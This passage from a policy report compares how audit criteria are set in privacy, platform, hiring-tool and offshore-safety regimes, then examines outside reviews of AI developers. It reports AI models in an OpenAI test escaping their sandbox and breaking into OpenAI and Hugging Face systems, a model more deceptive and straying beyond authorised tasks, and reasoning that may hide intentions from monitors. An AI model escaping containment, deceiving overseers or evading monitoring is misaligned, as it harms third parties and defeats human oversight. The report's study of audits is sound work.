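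Gray also goes too far in claiming that the assessments bore no resemblance to the accountants' generally accepted privacy principles. Facebook's assertion on developers repeats one of those principles almost word for word, with "third-party developers" in place of "third parties". The principles come with detailed criteria and sample controls, but Facebook wrote its own controls. A company can therefore start from a respected standard and still make most of the important choices itself.

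Gray's list of omissions is more persuasive. As far as the redacted versions show, nobody mapped where users' data went, tested whether users understood what they had agreed to, or compared the companies' conduct with their other public promises about privacy. Google's first assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating the company over the Safari browser, but the public version doesn't mention the case. If PwC had mapped the data leaving Facebook, it might have asked what app developers did with information about users' friends.

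She suggested that the FTC could reject this type of assessment or demand a more detailed one. She also quoted ISAE 3000's rule against misleading criteria, which the FTC could have used to argue that PwC should not have accepted criteria with such large gaps. However, her paper was a draft based on redacted documents, and the redacted pages may contain better tests than the ones she saw.

### What the FTC changed

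PwC's conclusions became less favourable after the scandal. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC's 2019 assessment criticised, among other things, how Facebook managed the privacy training that the order required. This suggests that the 2012 arrangement could produce critical findings, but it did so only after the FTC had reopened its investigation and Facebook was under public scrutiny.

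In July 2019 the FTC and Facebook agreed to a new order that included a $5 billion penalty, and a court approved it in April 2020. Under the *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), the assessor may use statements from Facebook's management, but no finding may "rely primarily" on them. The assessor must also identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient.

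Other provisions deal with problems from the PwC years:

- Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts, so it could not lawfully keep quiet about another Cambridge Analytica.
- The assessor must report gaps and weaknesses in the programme, not just whether the controls operated.
- If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through a period, the assessor must evaluate the new version for the time it was in effect and explain the basis for the change separately.
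- The FTC must approve the assessor, and Facebook can't remove one without a majority vote of an independent board committee.
- The programme now explicitly covers WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014.

The FTC probably achieved more by writing better criteria than through the rule on management's assertions, which gets most of the attention. Under the new order, each outside developer must certify every year what it uses each type of data for. If it doesn't, Facebook must cut off its access to that data. Facebook must also monitor developers with manual reviews and automated scans, and test their compliance at least once a year. An assessor can check all of this without deciding what "implicit" consent means.

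Facebook still sets some of the criteria it is audited against, because it assesses its own risks and designs many of the safeguards. An assessor who examined only those safeguards could repeat PwC's mistake, but the assessor's duty to look for gaps makes that less likely.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months from October 2020. It said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, Protiviti concluded that "substantial additional work" was needed.

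In the letter accompanying the same report, Facebook (2021) called the order a "watershed moment" and stressed that the programme now had the main foundations it needed. Both descriptions are accurate, but the public version blacks out the details of the gaps, so readers can't judge how serious they were.

When the FTC alleged in 2023 that Meta (formerly Facebook) had not fully complied with the order, FTC staff cited weaknesses that the assessor had identified. PwC's clean opinion of 2017 had given the regulator no such findings to act on. The FTC changed the criteria, the rules on evidence and the assessor's duties at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

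### Large platforms in the European Union

The legislature wrote the duties in the Digital Services Act, but platforms define many of the terms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Most of the first reports came out in November 2024.

The audits must give reasonable assurance. Because the reports are public, readers can see whether the auditor used the platform's definitions or its own test. EY used Facebook's 72-hour limit for handling complaints, while FTI Consulting applied its own test to X. Readers could rarely tell this from Facebook's privacy assessments.

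The overall verdicts are less useful. Auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative one makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of fifty gets the same verdict as one that fails thirty. This rule makes it hard to hide a failure in an average, but anyone comparing platforms has to read the individual conclusions and the benchmarks behind them.

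A platform that receives recommendations has a month to explain how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish both the audit and its response. These requirements give auditors some influence over weak procedures, and outsiders can check the following year whether the platform did what it said.

The European Commission isn't bound by an auditor's conclusions or a platform's definitions. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals against content decisions or submit supporting evidence. Meta disputed the finding. A benchmark of answering every appeal within 72 hours is precise and useful, but it measures only speed. If the Commission is right, meeting that benchmark would not solve the problem, because users still could not make a proper case.

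The legal duty applies even when a company defines it narrowly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches including a deceptive verification badge and poor data access for researchers. X could not have defended itself by showing that it met its own definition of deceptive design. An AI developer in California or Illinois is in a stronger position, because state law sets no limit on acceptable risk beyond the developer's own promises.

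The duties most like those in AI safety frameworks are also the vaguest. Platforms must assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to elections or children, and respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed a risk and adopted a measure, but it's much harder to establish that the measure was effective. Letting the platform define these terms doesn't remove that difficulty, and might hide it from readers of the audit.

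### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City does not let companies choose the metric. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that such a tool is in use.

The city specified the calculation. To get a group's "impact ratio", the auditor divides the tool's selection rate for that group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

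Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply with the law. The employer could face a separate discrimination claim, which gives it a reason not to publish.

Employers also have some choice about the data. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, so the ratio may poorly reflect its own. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. These rules have practical reasons, since ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable, but they give companies and auditors some of the control that a fixed metric was meant to remove.

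Employers have much more control over whether the law applies. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can easily check how much weight recruiters give the score.

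In *Null Compliance*, Wright and co-authors (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, fewer than 5% in each case. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance", because an employer with no report might have decided that the law did not cover its tool or might not use one.

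Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had the strongest reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. So the published figures can't show how hiring tools perform across the city.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement of the law. The city agency responsible for it had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

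The city set the measure of bias itself, so employers could not invent an easier one. This solved the problem with Facebook's assessments, but a fixed criterion does little if the company can avoid the audit. The laws for AI developers define more clearly who is covered, based on computing power and revenue. A developer could still narrow an audit in a similar way by choosing how to define "model" or deciding that a model has not reached a threshold.

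### Safety equipment on British oil platforms

British offshore operators write their own criteria for equipment whose failure could contribute to a major accident, or whose job is to prevent one or limit its effects. The system grew out of the inquiry into the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. The inquiry recommended that operators make the case that their installations are safe instead of just following detailed rules.

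Under the current regulations, from 2015, the operator identifies the critical equipment, such as fire pumps, gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, and then writes a performance standard for each item. The standard for a fire pump might specify how quickly it must start, how much water it must deliver and how long it must keep working in a fire. An independent and competent person, called the verifier, examines the equipment and reports problems.

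The operator must also invite the verifier to comment on the list of critical equipment and the plan for checking it, and must record any reservations the verifier has. For example, if the verifier objects that the list omits a ventilation system that keeps gas out of the living quarters, the operator can disagree, but the objection stays on file, where a government inspector can find it.

The verifier must also do more than check equipment against the performance standards, because the scheme must ensure that the equipment is suitable and remains in good condition. Suppose the operator's standard requires a pump to deliver 500 litres a minute, and the pump does so, but a likely fire would need 2,000. A reviewer checking only compliance would pass the pump. The verifier should raise the problem, because a pump that can't put out the fire isn't suitable.

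An operator can't start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which must show how the operator controls major risks. The operator also has a general duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a weak performance standard is not enough.

Verification hasn't kept all the equipment in good order. Between 2004 and 2007, the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment. Many senior managers were not making good use of the information they had about the equipment's condition. A follow-up review in 2009 found progress, but more work was still needed.

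Those results are a reason for caution about the British model. An independent verifier can record that a valve is faulty, but the operator has to repair it and may delay if the repair is expensive. Operators don't generally have to publish verifiers' reservations, so outsiders can't count how often verifiers object or how often operators act on the objections. The scheme relies on a regulator that can send its own inspectors to a platform and stop work there.

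### What made the criteria informative

| Case | Who set the criteria | Who could challenge them | Weakness that came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, partly by repeating the order | FTC, after the assessment | Clean conclusion despite Cambridge Analytica |
| Facebook, 2019 order | FTC for core duties, Facebook for many safeguards | Assessor, by reporting gaps | Public can't see the details of the gaps |
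| EU platforms | Legislature, with definitions from the platforms | Auditor and European Commission | Narrow definitions of vague duties |
| New York hiring tools | City for the metric, employer for whether it applied | City agency, which rarely did | Very few published audits |
| UK offshore equipment | Operator | Verifier and safety regulator | Poor maintenance on some installations |

These results depend less on who wrote the criteria than on whether someone has to compare the company's criteria with an outside requirement and report the result. Offshore operators write their own criteria and the regulator still learns something useful, while New York wrote a precise metric and received very little information. The offshore verifier has to consider whether equipment is suitable. PwC could have applied a similar requirement, since the 2012 order called for a programme "reasonably designed"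 to protect privacy, but it judged this by the company's own criteria.

Detailed criteria also helped when the auditor had to report against each one. An auditor checking Facebook's 2019 duties on developers can find a specific failure, such as a developer that kept its access without certifying how it used the data. The nine assertions were so broad that Facebook could have a serious failure and still receive a clean opinion. Like a SOC 1 report, the PwC assessments could have been useful to an expert who knew what the company's objectives left out, but most people who heard about them were not experts and could not see the controls.

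In each of the stronger cases, a public authority could also act on a bad result without the company's agreement. The auditors in all these schemes depend on fees from the companies they examine, as credit rating agencies often do, but the FTC, the European Commission and the offshore regulator don't.

AI safety frameworks have the advantage of being public, whereas the public first saw most of Facebook's assertions through freedom of information requests. That advantage shrinks if the important definitions are in a private basis of preparation.

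AI is harder to audit in other ways. An offshore engineer can measure a pump's flow and estimate from past fires how much water a new fire would need. Nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence how much help with a biological weapon is too much, so other experts would often dispute a verifier's objection to a developer's threshold. A written reservation would still be useful, because a regulator could learn from it where a competent outsider disagreed and why.

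Learning from failure is also more dangerous with AI. Journalists and a former employee exposed Cambridge Analytica's conduct, and the FTC then had time to write better criteria. The British offshore scheme followed the Piper Alpha disaster. If a developer's criteria miss a model's ability to help cause a catastrophe, the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

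## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

No AI developer appears to have published an independent review of whether it follows its safety framework. Outsiders have instead examined the arguments in developers' risk reports, tested models and investigated a serious incident. In most of this work, the developer had a large say in what the evaluators studied, while the evaluators had more freedom to choose their methods.

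### The compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised

By December 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised yearly compliance reviews, so the first should be due by now and may be overdue.

The lack of a published review doesn't prove that either company broke its promise. Anthropic promises to commission a review but doesn't promise to publish the result. In the online summary of its framework, G42 promises annual transparency reports but doesn't mention external reviews. Either company could have received a full report and kept it private, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

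Anthropic is more open about outside reviews of its Risk Reports. It says it will ask those reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, and it restricts only what they can publish about confidential information. A compliance review should be easier to publish than a review of a Risk Report, because findings such as whether the board received its papers on time would tell an attacker very little.

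Anthropic says its system for managing AI has been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI governance that Anthropic didn't write. But the certificate covers the management system that the standard describes, so a company could hold one while breaking a promise in its safety framework.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

Most published outside work on developers' own safety arguments comes from METR. This work began with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for duties its policy might impose in future, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

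According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic wanted METR to comment publicly on the substance of Anthropic's argument and on its redactions. METR judged the redactions by four criteria it had been given: their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements.

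METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review of it, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR also brought its own questions, in a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on.

One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would miss them. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR might never have learned this if it had only commented on the draft.

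METR could not verify everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective computing power had grown. The checklist answers remain unpublished.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. In one of the remaining disagreements, METR thought that Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

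METR was assessing whether Anthropic had made a good argument, not whether it had followed its policy. METR did ask whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. A compliance reviewer would have asked to check that answer against the log of reports.

### A survey of 16 employees

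METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

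The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. So even if all 16 employees had chosen "unlikely", Anthropic could not have concluded from their answers that the risk was very low.

Eleven employees chose that answer at first and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR said the accurate result was that the other fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

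METR also criticised the wording of the survey. Anthropic had told employees at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and had labelled the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

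METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A compliance review would probably have missed most of these problems. Anthropic's policy requires evidence about what its models can do, and a survey meets that requirement. The policy doesn't specify how many people to ask or what answers to offer them, so METR drew on its own studies of how AI affects programmers' work. An auditor who compared the report with the survey data would have found the miscounted answer, though.

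METR chose which claims in this part of the Risk Report to grade. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact the review but not block its publication.

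METR (2026) published two versions of this review in May, one covering the Risk Report as Anthropic first issued it and one that anticipated corrections. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic had miscounted an answer. If METR had published only the second version, they would have read that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

Anthropic's policy now lists the topics that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports will address. Four match the headings METR used in 2025: adequacy of information, analytical rigour, areas of disagreement and recommendations for reducing risk. The others are the four criteria for redactions. A reviewer covering these topics could reject Anthropic's main conclusion, but the list doesn't include compliance with the policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also request an outside review, but thezvi noted when writing about the August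 Risk Report that the Trust had not done so. METR later reviewed the report's section on automated research.

### The same questions for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without permission or control. The assessment didn't start from a developer's own argument, and all four companies took part voluntarily. In the same period, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour, according to a METR progress report (2026).

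Because METR applied the same assessment to four companies, none of them could look better by choosing an easier definition of the risk. But METR did not check the companies against their own frameworks, so its report doesn't show whether any of them had kept its promises.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI checked its account of the incident with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

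OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

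The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because a "yes" would make the behaviour look less typical of its models.

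OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to a shared system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators found support for the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The scope also excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed itself.

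The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. A compliance reviewer would have needed to examine at least the safeguards, since OpenAI promises them in its Preparedness Framework. The investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in detail without checking whether those safeguards were in place.

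OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations will always have this worry, even if the company applies no pressure.

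### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was applying the High classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

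*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

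If the Midas Project is right that the safeguards were missing, the verdict depends on the reading and on the model's abilities.

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough to require the safeguards (Midas Project) | Breach | Breach |
| The safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | No breach | Breach |

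OpenAI's position depends partly on whether GPT-5.3-Codex is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even under OpenAI's reading of its framework, someone has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

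Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is the stronger criticism because it holds on either reading. OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, so nobody outside the company had a chance to object to it before the release.

An auditor could have checked the Safety Advisory Group's records to see whether OpenAI adopted its reading months before the launch or only that week. The Midas Project had no access to those records, and SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

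The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding since. One good reason for leniency is that a company takes on extra duties early if it classifies a model as High before it has to. If regulators punish it for missing one of those duties, other companies may wait for firmer evidence before they classify their own models.

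A less well-documented dispute from April 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its safety analysis of the model on 7 April, and according to gentic.news, critics objected to that timing relative to the model's first releases outside the company. The current version of Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it "publicly" deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Unless a release to a limited group counts as public, Anthropic can let outsiders use such a model before publishing the analysis, although a separate 30-day deadline may apply to some models it uses internally.

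### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also enforce its own standards when no outsider requires it to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

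OpenAI tightened its standards over the summer. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI said it had held back certain larger training runs for longer while it raised its safety and security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before anyone in the company could use it.

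This case is evidence against the view that developers only write standards they expect to meet. OpenAI gave up a planned release of one of its main products, and no auditor or regulator is known to have forced it to. The incident in July had probably made another failure look more damaging, so the decision may be weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act in a year without such an incident.

Outsiders could verify that the model didn't come out in October, but they had to rely on OpenAI and press reports for the reason. They could not check how far the model had missed the standard, whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before it saw the results, or whether an earlier model had scored as badly and been released anyway. An auditor with access to the records could have checked all of this. The public is also more likely to hear about a standard that stopped a release than about one that a company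 quietly relaxed to allow a release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing their work on capabilities. Krywko reports the terms for Anthropic in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

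Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. But he worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, said the arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture".

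Both concerns fit METR's experience at OpenAI. The investigators talked to nine researchers there and learned from them how the company had assembled its data, but they also felt pressure to maintain a good working relationship. Rotating the evaluators might reduce that pressure without losing the benefits of talking to staff.

Anthropic announced the first of these partnerships in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies, and the press releases about the partnership did not address this possible conflict of interest. It is unclear whether Accenture can choose what it investigates or whether it will check compliance with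 Anthropic's policy.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- evaluators are independent of the company, have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings
- each company brings in several organisations with different expertise
- evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, subject only to limited redactions
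- companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results or for their choice of reasonable methods
- evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees.

The first condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture would not meet this condition if its work promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant.

None of the five conditions specifies who chooses the questions. The signatories want evaluators to examine a wide range of subjects, including safeguards and how companies train, deploy and oversee their models. But a company could accept all five conditions and still limit an evaluator to a single topic, such as whether its monitoring software works. The evaluator could choose how to test the software and publish embarrassing results without finding out whether the company had kept the promises in its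 framework. The access condition wouldn't help, because it covers access "for the purposes of their evaluations", and the company may have set those purposes.

The condition on retaliation protects evaluators but doesn't mention employees who speak to them. The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, which employees may avoid if they think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly. Anthropic's policy protects staff who report noncompliance through its internal process. A contract with embedded evaluators could extend the same protection to anyone who answers their questions.

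A short review period can limit the questions evaluators examine as much as a contract can. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to examine Astra before its release, according to NPR. It narrowed its assessment and ultimately got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that the Forum's letter recommends, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

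Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but they still negotiate the terms. Until a law changes that, an evaluator can at least insist on the right to add questions during the work, and can publish a list of any the company refused.

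## Who else could set the criteria

Developers have a good claim to write the criteria for their own audits, because they know their models better than anyone else. They can watch a model during training, and they often learn of a new ability or a weak safeguard long before outsiders do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn against fixing rules too early in a Carnegie Endowment report, and add that the companies' disclosures under California's law give lawmakers evidence for later rules. Twelve developers are each trying out their own framework, and a legislature can compare these before it copies any.

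Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Crowell & Moring reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded that figure, and that analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were among the most capable models of their time. Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but duties that apply to individual models may not cover those below it. If a legislature had also written test methods and pass marks into the law, it would have had more to amend.

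### The incentive to promise less

If auditors check only compliance, a developer can improve its chances of passing by promising less. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of missing any one commitment in a year, and the misses are independent. Cutting its commitments from 20 to 5 would lower its chance of at least one breach from 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) without making any model safer.

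A developer can also leave a promise in its framework but lower the standard. If it expects its filter to stop between 93% and 97% of test attacks, it might fail an audit after promising 95% but not after promising 90%. The developer can also word the promise vaguely. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a line from one framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", that nobody can meaningfully audit.

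Even when acting in good faith, engineers who know how often tests run late will ask for a longer deadline, and lawyers will ask for less binding wording. The advocacy group ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

Publication should instead push companies toward stronger frameworks, because critics can embarrass a company with a weak one. So far this pressure has not been very strong. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first one, none scored above 35%.

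Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can raise standards too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him describing how he asked new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei says that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice mainly to show they would fit in, which could give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. thezvi also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so rivals that matched them would still fall short.

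Recruits can easily see whether a company publishes risk reports, but few could say whether its capability thresholds are too high. Competition for staff is therefore more likely to spread visible practices than strict ones. Customers may put even less pressure on companies to be strict. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares AI with buildings. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because they could lose the building in a fire. Buyers of AI would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and some might see light oversight as a sign that the company concentrates on useful features.

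Competition can also lower standards. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment.

Developers don't always resist outside checks. The best evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which three technology industry groups opposed, according to NYU Stern. But under that law, auditors test the two companies against frameworks the companies write themselves.

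### Six alternatives

The speeds below are rough estimates, and real arrangements often combine several rows.

| Who decides | What they know best | How fast they can revise | How developers could capture them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature or regulator | What risks the public will accept | Years for a law, months for guidance | Lobbying, and hiring officials |
| Standards body | Good management practice | Usually years | Supplying most of the committee members |
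| Audit standards board | Audit methods | Months to years | Influencing its funding and appointments |
| Licensed verification organisations | Testing | Months | Choosing the most lenient one |
| The auditor of each developer | That developer's systems | From one audit to the next | Paying the fee and choosing a successor |
| Industry agreement | The newest models | Weeks, if everyone agrees | Developers already control it |

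### Legislators and regulators

A legislature has a better claim than anyone else in the table to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove its members. NYU Stern wants other states to go further than Illinois and set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. It also suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency could do this much faster than the legislature could amend the law, but the developer would still decide what the framework contains, even if audits improved.

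Companies can influence a law before an auditor applies it. New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but according to NYU Stern, the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

The people who know enough to write technical rules also move between government and AI developers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A state that refused to hire anyone with ties to developers would have few experts to choose from. A waiting period before switching sides is more practical, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends one for moves in either direction between auditors and the industry.

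### Standards bodies

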